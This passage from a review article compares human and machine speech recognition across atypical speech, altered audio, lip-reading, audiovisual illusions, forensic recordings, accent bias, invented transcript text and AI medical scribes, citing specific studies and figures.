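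The general training still helped when combined with the teenager's recordings. A version trained without it did equally well on scripted conversations, but its error rate on spontaneous speech was 0.949, compared with 0.637 for the full system. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025) makes a broader comparison of models trained on speech from typical speakers, one individual, other people with dysarthria, or a mixture.

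The researchers did not measure whether the recogniser and the assistants failed on the same words. The teenager noticed one shared weakness, the names of rockets and space shuttles, which most people also fail to understand.

### A recogniser with thirteen words

Mulfari, Cardile and colleagues (2026), in *Case Report*, found a larger advantage for a tailored recogniser. The speaker was a 34-year-old Italian woman who had dysarthria and global aphasia, a severe loss of the ability to produce and understand language, after a brain haemorrhage at 19. The recogniser identified 72.65% of 936 recordings, while 12 rehabilitation professionals averaged 56.75% on 26 recordings.

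The recogniser had an easier test than the professionals. It had to choose one of 13 words it had trained on, such as "open" or "left", so a blind guess had a one in 13 chance of being right. The professionals could answer with any word. They recognised "ok" every time but "apri" ("open") in only 4 of 24 attempts. A listener could mistake "apri" for any similar Italian word, whereas the recogniser could only confuse it with the other 12 words on its list.

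The professionals knew the patient, but to avoid bias, Mulfari and colleagues excluded the speech therapists treating her, who might well have understood her best. Even without them, individual scores ranged from 38.5% to 73.1%, so the best listener matched the recogniser despite having a harder task.

The choice of recordings could also have affected the result. The recogniser got 84.1% right when the woman had just heard the word and 54.6% when she had to name a picture. People with aphasia sometimes say a different word from the one they intend, so some of the recogniser's errors in the picture task may have been correct transcriptions of the wrong word. Nobody logged which recordings the professionals heard, so their answers can't be compared with the recogniser's item by item.

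### Similar scores without the same errors

In research, the standard way to measure how intelligible a patient's speech is is to have strangers transcribe it. This takes more time than most speech therapists have, so clinics more often use ratings of how easy the speech is to understand. Researchers have therefore tested whether a speech recogniser's scores correlate with listeners' scores across patients. The most accurate recogniser may not be the best for this purpose. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Intelligibility Assessment in Children With Dysarthria*, Choi, Moya-Galé and colleagues distinguish a recogniser's accuracy from its comparability with listeners. They tested five recognisers and 168 adults on the speech of 20 children with cerebral palsy. A medium-sized Whisper model's scores correlated more strongly with the adults' transcription scores than a large one's did.

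*Automated Assessment of Word- and Sentence-Level Speech Intelligibility* (Carl and Icht, 2025) also compared the answers word by word. The study tested Whisper large-v3 on English and Hebrew speakers with Down syndrome, which often affects the control and planning of speech movements. Three listeners transcribed each word. Whisper counted as agreeing with them on a word if its result, right or wrong, matched that of at least two listeners.

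| Single words | Listeners' accuracy | Whisper's accuracy | Correlation across speakers | Agreement on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (8 speakers) | 56% | 59% | 0.98 | 91% |
| Hebrew (24 speakers) | 80% | 64% | 0.81 | 74% |

The correlation uses only the total errors per speaker for listeners and for the recogniser, so it does not show which words either missed. Suppose three speakers each say ten words, and listeners miss one word from the first speaker, three from the second and five from the third. If a recogniser misses the same number from each speaker but always different words, the correlation is still 1.

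Agreement on words is more informative, but some of it would arise by chance. The averages and spreads that Carl and Icht report imply chance agreement of about 61% in both languages. Correcting for this gives an error consistency (κ) of roughly 0.77 for English and 0.34 for Hebrew. Whisper and the listeners tended to miss the same words in English, but the overlap in Hebrew was much weaker than a correlation of 0.81 might suggest. Neither κ value shows whether Whisper and the listeners wrote the same wrong word.

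The two correlations are also hard to compare. The listeners' scores ranged from 17% to 81% for the English speakers and from 57% to 96% for the Hebrew speakers. A wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach, because even a crude measure can separate speakers people hardly understand from those they mostly understand. With only eight English speakers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.98 runs from about 0.89 to almost 1.

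A recogniser can also correlate highly with listeners and still be much less accurate. One that always scored 40 points below them would correlate perfectly. On Hebrew sentences from speakers with Down syndrome, listeners got 67% of words right and Whisper got 27%, though the correlation was only 0.48. For sentences, Carl and Icht used a different measure of agreement, which was how often Whisper did at least as well as the average listener. Whisper did so on 15% of sentences. This measure rises when listeners do badly, so it is not comparable with agreement on single words.

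Whisper also had difficulty with Hebrew sentences from speakers without Down syndrome. It got 94% right on words but 79% on sentences, while listeners got 98% on both. In the English experiment by Chen and colleagues, sentences had helped Whisper. The Hebrew sentences used different words from the single-word test, and the ones spoken by people without Down syndrome were hard to predict. Whisper has also had much less training in Hebrew than in English, so it may be less able to use the context in Hebrew sentences.

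## Experiments that isolate single cues in speech

Accented and impaired speech differs from ordinary speech in many ways at once, so a recogniser's poor score on it does not show which part of the signal the recogniser failed to use. Researchers therefore alter clean recordings to destroy one property of the sound and keep another. If people still understand an altered recording, they must be relying on something that survived, and a recogniser that fails on the same recording must depend on something people can do without.

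A whole sentence played backwards is unintelligible, but people can follow it easily if it is cut into very short pieces and each piece is reversed in place. By lengthening the pieces until recognition fails, researchers can measure how precisely an observer needs to know the order of sounds.

Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, applied eight alterations of this kind to the input of four recognisers, all older than Whisper. Deep Speech is a recurrent network, which retains information about earlier sound, and Silero is a convolutional network. Fairseq S2T and wav2vec 2.0 combine convolutional layers with a transformer. Wav2vec 2.0 takes in the raw waveform, while the other three use a spectrogram, which shows the energy at each frequency over time. All four were trained on audiobook recordings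 and got about 80% of words right on unaltered speech.

Adolfi and colleagues took their human results from earlier experiments, some from as far back as 1950, instead of testing listeners. They then looked for curves of the same shape in the recognisers' scores. Their study can therefore show whether people and recognisers tolerate the same alterations, but not whether they get the same words wrong.

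### Shuffled and reversed speech

Digital sound is a series of numbers called samples, often 16,000 per second. Shuffling randomly reorders the samples within each window of time. This destroys the balance of frequencies as well as the order of events, so speech soon turns into noise. People's recognition drops steeply as the window gets longer. The four recognisers' accuracy fell at different rates, but they all failed at about 2 milliseconds, or 32 samples.

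Reversal plays the samples in each window backwards, which changes their order but keeps the average strength of each frequency the same. People understand such speech perfectly with windows of 5 to 50 milliseconds, and partly with windows of more than 100 milliseconds, even though some of the changes that distinguish speech sounds happen within a single window. The recognisers' curves closely followed the human one. At this scale, people and recognisers apparently do not need the exact order of events as long as the frequencies are preserved.

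### Changes of speed, mosaics and chimeras

Time warping speeds speech up or slows it down without changing the pitch. People make the fewest errors at normal speed and can cope, with declining accuracy, until speech is three or four times as fast or as slow. Speeding speech up causes more errors than slowing it down. The recognisers showed the same U-shaped error curve and also did worse on sped-up speech than on slowed speech.

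Mosaic speech is the audio equivalent of a pixelated photograph. A program divides the sound into cells of time and frequency, averages the loudness within each cell, and uses the averages to shape noise. Both people and the recognisers did better on mosaic speech than on reversed speech with windows of the same length.

A chimera combines parts of two sounds. In each frequency band, a program separates the envelope, which is the slow rise and fall in loudness, from the fine structure, which is the rapid vibration underneath. It then combines the envelope of speech with the fine structure of noise, or the other way round. More bands make the speech easier to understand when it supplies the envelope and harder when it supplies the fine structure. Adolfi and colleagues found both effects in the recognisers. People also tolerate reversal better when it affects the envelopes but not the fine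 structure of the speech, and the recognisers did too.

The agreement is striking because none of the recognisers had been trained on these sounds, but it doesn't prove that they process speech as people do. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the curves may reflect where speech carries its information. If so, removing that information would impair any listener, however it processed speech.

### Noise bursts and silent gaps

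Masking covers part of each window with noise, and silencing removes the same part. If the windows are long, half of the speech disappears in large chunks, and people do moderately badly. With shorter windows, their performance recovers almost completely because they hear part of nearly every word. They do worst with even shorter windows, then improve slightly at the shortest.

Some recognisers got worse as the masking windows shrank from 1,000 to 100 milliseconds, a range over which people get better, and then did best at 50 milliseconds or less. The curve for wav2vec 2.0 had the most human-like shape, though its error rates still differed from people's. Its training may be part of the reason, because it learned partly by identifying hidden stretches of speech.

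### Repackaged speech

Repackaging produced the clearest difference between people and machines. In repackaging, a program cuts speech into windows, compresses each one and adds silence after it. For example, 250 milliseconds of speech might be compressed to 83 and followed by 167 milliseconds of silence. The sentence keeps its original length but becomes a series of short bursts of very fast speech.

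People find speech at almost three times its normal speed very hard to follow, but they understand it much better when silent gaps restore its original duration, even though the gaps contain no information about the words. Longer gaps make comprehension worse again, so people's errors form another U-shaped curve. Several research groups have replicated this result since 2009.

All four recognisers got steadily worse as the silences grew. Adolfi and colleagues varied the compression, the window length and the amount of silence, and found no setting at which any recogniser's performance recovered.

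The human recovery has several possible explanations. The silences may restore the original rhythm of rises in loudness, which listeners may use to find syllables. They may also realign the speech with rhythms of brain activity that divide sound into chunks. In a related account, the brain analyses speech over short spans (about 25 to 50 milliseconds) and longer ones (about 150 to 250 milliseconds) at the same time, so it can rely on the longer spans when compression distorts the short ones.

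All of these accounts depend on some internal timing that ordinary recognisers lack. A listener has to keep up with speech as it arrives, and a pause may give the brain time to finish processing one burst before the next arrives. A recogniser working on a stored recording doesn't have to keep up, so the pause is only an unfamiliar gap in the middle of a word.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that more training or larger networks would not fix the failure, and that recognisers probably need a different architecture. They did not train a recogniser on repackaged speech to test this. In vision, Burgert and colleagues found that better training alone could reduce a weakness that had looked built in. But even if training did fix the failure in speech, it would not explain how people understand such speech without practice.

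### Timing and missing sounds in newer recognisers

Nobody appears to have repeated the repackaging test on Whisper or a later recogniser. The nearest experiment is in *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which studied pairs such as "pill" and "peel". The two vowels differ in quality, and the one in "peel" is also longer. How long a vowel seems depends on the speech around it. Slow speech early in a sentence makes a later vowel seem shorter, while slowing down just before the word makes its vowel seem longer.

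The researchers built a speech synthesiser that slowed down only around words like "peel", and compared it with one that slowed everything. The listeners were 56 native speakers of French, who often confuse English vowels such as those in "peel" and "pill". In sentences with one such word, targeted slowing cut their errors on the longer vowels from 60% to 30%. Slowing everything raised their errors on the shorter vowels from 17% to 30%. Listeners did not notice the benefit of targeted slowing, and rated a version that also slowed words like "pill" as clearer.

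Whisper responded differently, getting 21.4% of the target words wrong at the original speed and 16.4% when all the speech was slowed, while targeted slowing hardly helped. The original speech was quite fast, with sounds lasting three quarters as long as the synthesiser's usual durations, so Whisper may simply have done better on speech closer to a normal pace.

Tuttösí and colleagues conclude that Whisper does not use duration as people do, but its errors complicate this conclusion. At the original speed, 71% of its errors on target words were confusions within a pair, such as "pill" for "peel". With targeted slowing, the share fell to 29%. The total number of errors hardly changed, so targeted slowing must have more than halved the confusions it was meant to prevent, while other errors, such as "peak" for "peel", replaced them. The French listeners chose from four words, so they had much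 less opportunity to make those other errors. They also don't represent all listeners, because native English speakers used these timing cues only when noise or poor synthesis had made the vowel unclear.

Other experiments remove a single speech sound. People often hear a word as complete even when a cough has replaced one of its consonants, an effect called phonemic restoration. Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2026), in *Under the hood*, tested for this effect in wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper large-v3 by adding noise to individual sounds in real and invented words, or by replacing the sounds with noise or silence. According to *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026), the experiment showed restoration in both recognisers.

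That paper reports a similar effect when speakers themselves leave out a sound. In African American English, a word ending in "nt" or "nd" may lose its last consonant. A simple classifier could still tell the two endings apart with about 93% to 96% accuracy, using the activity inside smaller versions of the two recognisers. This shows that the recognisers keep information about the missing consonant, but it doesn't show that they use it as listeners do. The information could come from traces in the neighbouring sounds or from familiarity with the word.

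### Signals that only a network recognises

Adolfi and colleagues started with alterations that people tolerate and checked whether networks tolerate them too. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead searched for changes that make no difference to a network and then tested people on the results.

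In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look identical. A model metamer is a sound or image that produces nearly the same activity in a network as a natural one, though the two may look or sound nothing alike. To make one, Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activity at a chosen stage as it processed a natural signal x. They then started with random noise, x′, and adjusted it step by step to reduce

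‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where f gives the activity at that stage. Each later stage depends only on the one before, so once the activity matches, the rest of the network responds in the same way to both signals and gives them the same label.

A network has to ignore some differences between sounds, such as whether "water" is spoken in a high or low voice. If it ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise its metamers. Feather and colleagues tested this with two networks that had learned to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Twenty listeners heard the metamers and typed their answers, choosing from 793 words.

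Listeners were markedly worse at recognising metamers from the networks' later stages, many of which sounded like noise. The networks still recognised these metamers as well as they recognised natural speech. Results were similar for ten image classifiers. People were close to guessing on metamers from the classifiers' last stages, even with only 16 categories to choose from, and their wrong answers showed no reliable pattern.

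The failure also occurred in image networks trained without labels and in networks trained on restyled pictures to make them rely more on shape. Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in both sound and vision, but late-stage metamers were still much harder to recognise than natural signals. In the speech networks, this training helped most when the small adversarial changes were applied to a stage that imitates the inner ear instead of to the waveform.

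Other networks also tended not to recognise the metamers that people could not recognise. Each network therefore seems to have its own invariances, beyond those the task requires. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this for images. Late-stage metamers of a single network were still unrecognisable, but metamers that matched several networks at once could look natural.

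A network could pass the test without perceiving as people do. One that kept every detail of a sound would pass easily, because its metamers would be copies of the original. Failing is more informative, but it doesn't predict how often a network will make strange mistakes on real recordings, since street noise is very unlikely to produce so precisely the same activity in a network as a speech sound does. Both speech networks only picked a word from a fixed list, so the result may not hold to the same degree for recognisers that transcribe whole sentences.

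### Lip-reading

Removing the sound leaves only the movements of the face. Many speech sounds, such as "p", "b" and "m", look the same because the lips close to make them. Researchers call a group of look-alike sounds a viseme. Jain and Harte (2026) used visemes in *The Lipreading Gap* to compare the errors of people and lip-reading models.

The human answers came from an existing dataset in which 410 native English speakers watched silent clips of single words and tried to identify each word. At least ten people saw each word. Jain and Harte gave 2,189 of the clips to four models. Two were versions of Auto-AVSR, which was trained on labelled video, and the third was AV-HuBERT, which was trained mostly on unlabelled video. The fourth, VSP-LLM, passes AV-HuBERT's visual features to Llama 2, a large language model from 2023. The viseme score in the table is the share of mouth shapes that an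 answer got right. The last column gives the correlation between each model's results on individual words and people's. The human figure in that column is the correlation between two groups of people.

| Observer | Word error rate | Character error rate | Viseme score | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 65% | 53% | 0.74 |
| Auto-AVSR Large | 65% | 30% | 82% | 0.37 |
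| Auto-AVSR Small | 111% | 56% | 66% | 0.30 |
| AV-HuBERT | 96% | 47% | 71% | 0.28 |
| VSP-LLM | 198% | 106% | 44% | 0.17 |

Only Auto-AVSR Large had a lower word error rate than people, but on the other scores AV-HuBERT and the small Auto-AVSR model also came closer to the right word than people did. These two models' word error rates are high partly because they sometimes transcribed one word as several. The models were trained on continuous speech, whereas people presumably knew that each clip contained a single word.

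Auto-AVSR Large outperformed people most on the mouth shapes that people find hardest. People identified "k", "g" and "ng", which the tongue forms out of sight, 33% of the time, while the model identified them 75% of the time. It also confused similar mouth shapes less often. For example, it mistook "t", "d" or "n" for "s" or "z" about eight percentage points less often than people did. AV-HuBERT and the smaller Auto-AVSR model had nearly the same pattern of confusions.

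VSP-LLM did worse than people on some of the clearest mouth shapes, including "f" and "v". It also made a different kind of error, often writing a fluent phrase that had little to do with the speaker's lip movements. It transcribed "gondola" as "you are not alone" and "acupuncture" as "neurobiology of". Wrong human guesses for "gondola" included "hotel" and "cook", which are shorter. Other models sometimes made the same kind of error as VSP-LLM. For example, the smaller Auto-AVSR model transcribed "gondola" as "you are still alive".

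Jain and Harte argue that all the models depend mainly on language patterns. The models' word errors correlated more strongly with how common a word was in a set of training transcripts (0.35 on average) than with how hard it was for people to lip-read (0.22). This is moderate evidence at best, because people may also find common words easier to lip-read. Correlating people's errors with how common the words are would show whether the models are unusual.

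The researchers also built a program that saw no video. It received the first three sounds of each word and guessed the rest from patterns in the training text. It got 41% of words right, compared with 35% for Auto-AVSR Large and 17% for people. But a lip-reader never knows the first three sounds for certain. The program's score shows that few words share the same first three sounds, but it does not prove that the models guess this way. The models may also detect movements too subtle for people to see.

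The gap in the last column of the table probably overstates how much the models differ from human lip-readers, because the human figure of 0.74 is a split-half ceiling. Each model gave only one answer per word, and a single lip-reader's answers would also correlate with the group's at well below 0.74.

Jain and Harte also found that the clarity of a word's mouth movements correlated much more strongly with people's viseme scores (0.88) than with those of Auto-AVSR Large (0.29). However, the clarity ratings come from the same human answers as the human scores, so a high correlation for people is almost guaranteed. It is more useful to compare the easier and harder halves of the words, between which the viseme score fell from 66% to 41% for people but only from 88% to 76% for the model.

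### When the lips and the voice disagree

If a video shows someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", many people hear "da", a sound between the two. This is the McGurk effect, which two psychologists described in 1976. Researchers can use it to study how an observer combines sound and sight, because the observer's answer may match the voice, the lips or neither.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A deep neural network model of audiovisual speech recognition*, played such clips from eight talkers to AV-HuBERT, this time with sound. They compared its answers with those that 100 people had given to the same clips in an earlier study. To imitate differences between people, they made 100 copies of the network and added slight random changes to each. The table shows the first sound in the answers.

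| First sound reported | People | AV-HuBERT copies |
|---|---|---|
| "b", as in the soundtrack | 44% | 41% |
| "d", "th" or "t", a compromise | 41% | 21% |
| "g", as on the lips | 6% | 0.3% |
| No consonant, such as "ah" | 3% | 30% |
| "f" | 2% | 6% |

People and the network gave answers that did not match the soundtrack about equally often (56% and 59%), but this overall rate of illusion hides a difference in the kinds of answers they gave. People gave a compromise answer about twice as often as the network, which often left out the consonant. When the network saw "ga" without sound, it gave an answer with no consonant 58% of the time. Many of its "ah" answers to the mismatched clips may therefore have come from its reading of the lips alone, not from combining lips and voice.

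The network did combine the two sources to some extent, since compromise answers were much rarer when it had only the sound (0.2%) or only the video (6%). Copies of the network varied less than people did, ranging from 38% to 85%, while individual people ranged from never experiencing the illusion to always experiencing it. The narrower range is unsurprising because the copies all had the same training.

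A smaller experiment found the opposite for compromise answers. In *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise* (Portillo López, 2026), AV-HuBERT gave them in 68% of its answers to 25 Spanish clips, while 44 people, who saw one clip each, gave them 48% of the time. Portillo López also concludes that the network's responses vary less than people's, but the analysis tracked the network's probabilities for only "ba", "da" and "ga", which would hide answers such as "ah". When Ma and colleagues let the network write anything, its answers began with 18 different sounds, compared with 17 for people.

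How much lip movements influence a network depends on its training data. Grasse and Tata (2024), in *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect*, paired real words, such as the sound of "bat" with the lips of "vet", which can produce "vat". They compared networks trained on clean speech with versions trained on noisy speech. In every case, training with noise made the network more likely to choose the word on the lips or a blend such as "vat". Training on noisy speech presumably teaches a network to rely more on the face.

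In one small network, the influence of the lips grew as the training noise rose to 5 dB above the speech. When the training noise was 10 or 15 dB above the speech, the lips had no influence, even though the network still identified ordinary clips well. Grasse and Tata could not explain this loss of influence.

They also found that networks chose the compromise less often than 14 human volunteers did. However, the volunteers often chose it even when the screen was blank (74% of the time, according to one chart's caption). Many may have misheard "bat" as "vat", so their answers to the videos don't reliably measure how much seeing the speaker's lips affected them.

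A similar problem affects tests of illusions that involve sound alone. *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) tested audio-language models on sounds that reliably mislead listeners and on matched sounds that do not. On a scale where people score 1, the best model averaged 0.455, while a program that ignored the audio and always gave the answer typical of the illusion would score 0.799. On illusions that arise from the physical properties of sound, the two models that gave human-like answers did worse than chance on the matched sounds, so at least some of their apparent illusions came from a bias toward one answer.

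## Failures of speech recognisers in use

Everyday recordings often combine several difficulties. People talk over one another, far from the microphone, with music or machinery in the background, and there may be no reliable record of what they said. Studies of such recordings are more realistic than laboratory tests, but their results are harder to explain.

### Indistinct recordings as evidence

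A covert recording can be powerful evidence in a criminal trial, but it may be so indistinct that a court cannot follow it without a transcript. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley note in *Automatic transcription in policing contexts* that police forces in England and Wales can now easily obtain speech recognisers, but that few researchers have studied how well these work on police recordings.

In *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, Loakes tested eight commercial services at the University of Melbourne in 2023. On a clear recording of a woman introducing herself in 25 words, AssemblyAI and Descript made no errors. The other recording was 44 seconds of a band rehearsal, containing 116 words, in which four people talked over instruments and one another at varying distances from a phone. Loakes had video of the rehearsal and checked the wording with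 one of the speakers, so the reference transcript did not depend on the audio alone. The table shows four of the attempts to transcribe the rehearsal.

| Service (2023) | Words written | Words right | Spoken words missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, March | 21 | 21 | 82% |
| Sonix | 53 | 20 | 83% |
| Whisper, June | 80 | 58 | 50% |
| Whisper, August | 96 | 55 | 53% |

Whisper's June transcript was the best, but it still missed half the words. Its March transcript scored almost the same as Sonix's, though it contained only a few phrases from the one woman in the room, all of them correct, while most of Sonix's transcript was wrong. When one musician asked, "You gonna give us a hand signal or tell us what you do", Sonix transcribed it as "How are you gonna go through this with the High Court, huh?"

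An invented question about the High Court could do damage in a criminal case, where there is usually no video to check it against and no cooperative speaker to correct it. Playing the recording in court is a weak safeguard, because people who have read a transcript tend to hear what it led them to expect, even if it is wrong. If the transcript has a gap instead, they can at least listen without that expectation. Sonix warned that its accuracy might be low, but the warning applied to the whole file and did not show which lines to distrust.

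The output also changed with details unrelated to what the musicians said. In August, Whisper correctly transcribed a question about "another big drum fill" from one version of the file, but it transcribed the question as "What about not being comfortable with my weight?" from a compressed version of the same recording.

Loakes concludes that such audio is unsuitable for automatic transcription and recommends that people transcribe it systematically. But people find it very hard too. In an earlier experiment that Loakes describes, 40 people transcribed a passage from the same rehearsal, and the best 11 got between 50% and 62% of it right. Whisper's best attempt was about as good as the weakest of those 11, though the passages may not have been identical. When Love and Wright gave similar recordings to eight trained transcribers, all eight agreed on fewer than 3% of the speakers' turns. The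 case for human transcribers therefore depends less on accuracy than on their ability to mark what they could not hear.

### Who gets more errors

In 2020, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues found that five commercial recognisers had average word error rates of 35% for African American speakers and 19% for white speakers. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) investigated which sounds cause such gaps, using recordings of four African American, four white, four ChicanX (Mexican American) and four Yakama (Native American) speakers from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. All the speakers read words from a list in the frame "write ___ today", so differences in vocabulary or grammar cannot explain the results.

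| Word error rate (2022 tests) | African American | White | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

The gap between groups varied by product. Amazon's recogniser made the fewest errors for every group. IBM's was equally accurate for African American and white speakers but did much worse for ChicanX speakers.

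Scott and colleagues looked for errors on words pronounced with one of eleven known features. The two vowel features that stood out for African American speakers were keeping the vowels of "cot" and "caught" apart, which many Americans no longer do, and pronouncing "pin" and "pen" alike. ChicanX speakers had about as many errors linked to the "cot" and "caught" vowels, but none linked to "pin" and "pen". For Yakama speakers, the main feature was shortening a group of consonants at the end of a word, as when "test" sounds like "tess".

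Pronouncing "cot" and "caught" with different vowels caused errors, which is surprising because the difference gives a recogniser more information. Scott and colleagues suggest that the recognisers were trained mainly on speech from people who merge the two vowels, so they had few examples of the separate vowel in "caught".

There is little evidence for these particular features. Google's recogniser made five errors linked to the "cot" and "caught" vowels for African American speakers and one for white speakers, out of more than 1,300 errors for each group. Together, the two vowel features and the shortened consonants coincided with less than 1% of the errors for every group and product. Pronunciation probably explains most of the gap, because everyone read the same kind of material, but these features account for very little of it.

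Transcript errors can also lower people's opinion of the speaker. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 Americans one-minute talks with either accurate subtitles or faulty ones from Google Meet. They used software to give the same speakers an American or an Indian accent. Faulty subtitles lowered ratings of the speaker by about half a point on a five-point scale, whatever the accent. A speaker whose accent causes more subtitle errors is therefore likely to get lower ratings, even from viewers who don't mind the accent.

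### Invented text in recorded interviews

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper invents text when transcribing real conversations, using 13,140 short segments of interviews with people who had aphasia and a control group. The invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so the researchers ran every segment twice in spring 2023 and checked by hand the transcripts that differed and were too long.

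The study found invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invented text that was the same in both transcriptions. In one segment, a speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

The researchers classed 38% of the transcripts containing invented text as harmful. Some included violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes (19%), some included made-up names, relationships or illnesses (13%), and some included a web address or wording like a video presenter's (8%).

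Invented text was more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the control group (1.2%). Pauses also took up more of the recordings of people with aphasia (41% against 15%), and during a pause an attention decoder has little input besides its own previous text. But within each group, segments with invented text had only slightly more silence than the others, so pauses are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

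If 1.4% of segments contain invented text, and these errors are independent, an interview of 100 segments, or about 18 minutes, has a 76% chance of containing at least one. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports invented sentences in four of 16 whole conversations. In one, Whisper added a line about a beloved wife to a person's description of their mother's death.

Whisper also sometimes makes utterances more grammatical or complete than what the speaker said, and these changes are harder to notice. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) describes a manual check of Whisper's errors that found such changes in 84 utterances (42%). They might help someone reading a lecture, but they would mislead a researcher studying how families talk or a lawyer who needs the exact words.

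### Whisper and its successors

Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, and found invented text in the transcripts of only 12. In the spring, 83% of runs on the same segments had produced invented text, so chance variation cannot explain the drop. Five rival companies' recognisers produced no comparable text on these segments, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. However, they had chosen the segments because Whisper failed on them, and a rival might have failed on others.

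The problem also occurs in newer recognisers. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR wrote text for 25% to 29% of recordings that contained only noise.

Whisper is still widely used. Zolkepli (2026) reports in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that people download its large-v3 version about 4.6 million times a month. Zolkepli found that this version wrote words for 62% of recordings of a quiet room, 97% of music clips and 90% of other sounds without speech.

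Published rates of invented text for the same model vary widely. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 result of 40.3% on audio without speech, while Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9%. The rate depends on which sounds are tested and what counts as invented text. If a lone full stop counts, Zolkepli's rate rises to 100% for all three kinds of recording.

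Ordinary test collections can hide the failure almost entirely. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips whose transcripts contained long repetitions or words where there was no speech. Such clips made up 54.7% of a collection of unedited YouTube audio but only 0.41% of one made from podcasts and YouTube videos, because the second collection's creators had kept only the parts with speech.

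Several fixes reduce the problem. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal activity as it processed a recording, which lowered the rate they measured from 86.9% to 27.3% with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no such loss.

Training a recogniser not to invent words can also make it miss real speech. One Malaysian version of Whisper, trained partly on sounds without speech, wrote words for only 17% of the quiet recordings. But it wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase really was repeated, so it had learned to write less in general. Zolkepli therefore added synthetic recordings of voices saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of the quiet recordings and recovered 83% of really spoken phrases, up from 70% for the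 original. On a harder set of real recordings without a voice, it still wrote words for 48%.

### Similar scores, different failures

*Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) compared four recognisers that people might use to give a robot spoken commands. All had done well on standard benchmarks. The table shows their word error rates on four of the study's eight public datasets.

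| Recogniser | TED talks | Accented reading | Dementia patients and controls | Children with cleft palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.6% | 5.4% | 33.0% | 297% |
| CrisperWhisper | 7.6% | 6.1% | 57.8% | 251% |
| Canary-1B | 6.3% | 2.9% | 32.9% | 668% |
| Parakeet-TDT-1.1B | 6.6% | 3.2% | 37.1% | 170% |

Canary and Parakeet have almost equal error rates on the first two datasets, but on the children's recordings Canary's is about four times as high as Parakeet's. Many of these recordings contain a single word or syllable, so one invented sentence can add several hundred percentage points to the error rate. The recognisers also sometimes mistook the language and wrote strings of Arabic or Korean characters.

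Pekarek Rosin and colleagues suggest that Parakeet invented less text because its transducer builds text from single characters instead of longer pieces of words. But the four recognisers also differ in their training data, so the comparison cannot confirm this. In practice, a robot that receives a stray syllable can ask the child to repeat the word, but it may act on a long invented sentence.

### Notes from the doctor's office

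Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical notes. In most scribes, a speech recogniser transcribes the conversation and a language model turns the transcript into notes, and either can introduce errors.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province tested AI scribes before approving 20 suppliers. Each supplier's product wrote notes for the same two simulated consultations. Nine of the 20 invented content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed key details about mental health in at least one consultation. Accuracy counted for only 4% of a supplier's score, with no minimum, so a product could have scored zero on it and still won approval.

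Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients* reports that the responsible minister replied that these errors had occurred in testing, not in doctors' use. About 5,000 doctors in Ontario were using AI scribes at the time. In England, errors have already reached patients' records. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found errors in both drug names and diagnoses.

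Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Two AI models reviewed possible errors in the 565 notes and were told to reject any that had a defensible explanation. A third model settled disagreements. The models confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of the notes. Two scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. Clinicians checked 33 of the confirmed failures and agreed with 32.

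The failure rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. In a sample of the notes, the share with a failure ranged from 28% under one standard to 97% under another. The rate also doesn't measure mishearing, because one of the three products received written transcripts instead of audio.

Notes written by people also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by the manufacturer of one AI scribe, which found invented content in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same consultations. They also cite a larger comparison of 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, in which raters preferred the human notes on every measure of quality.

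### Adding human listeners

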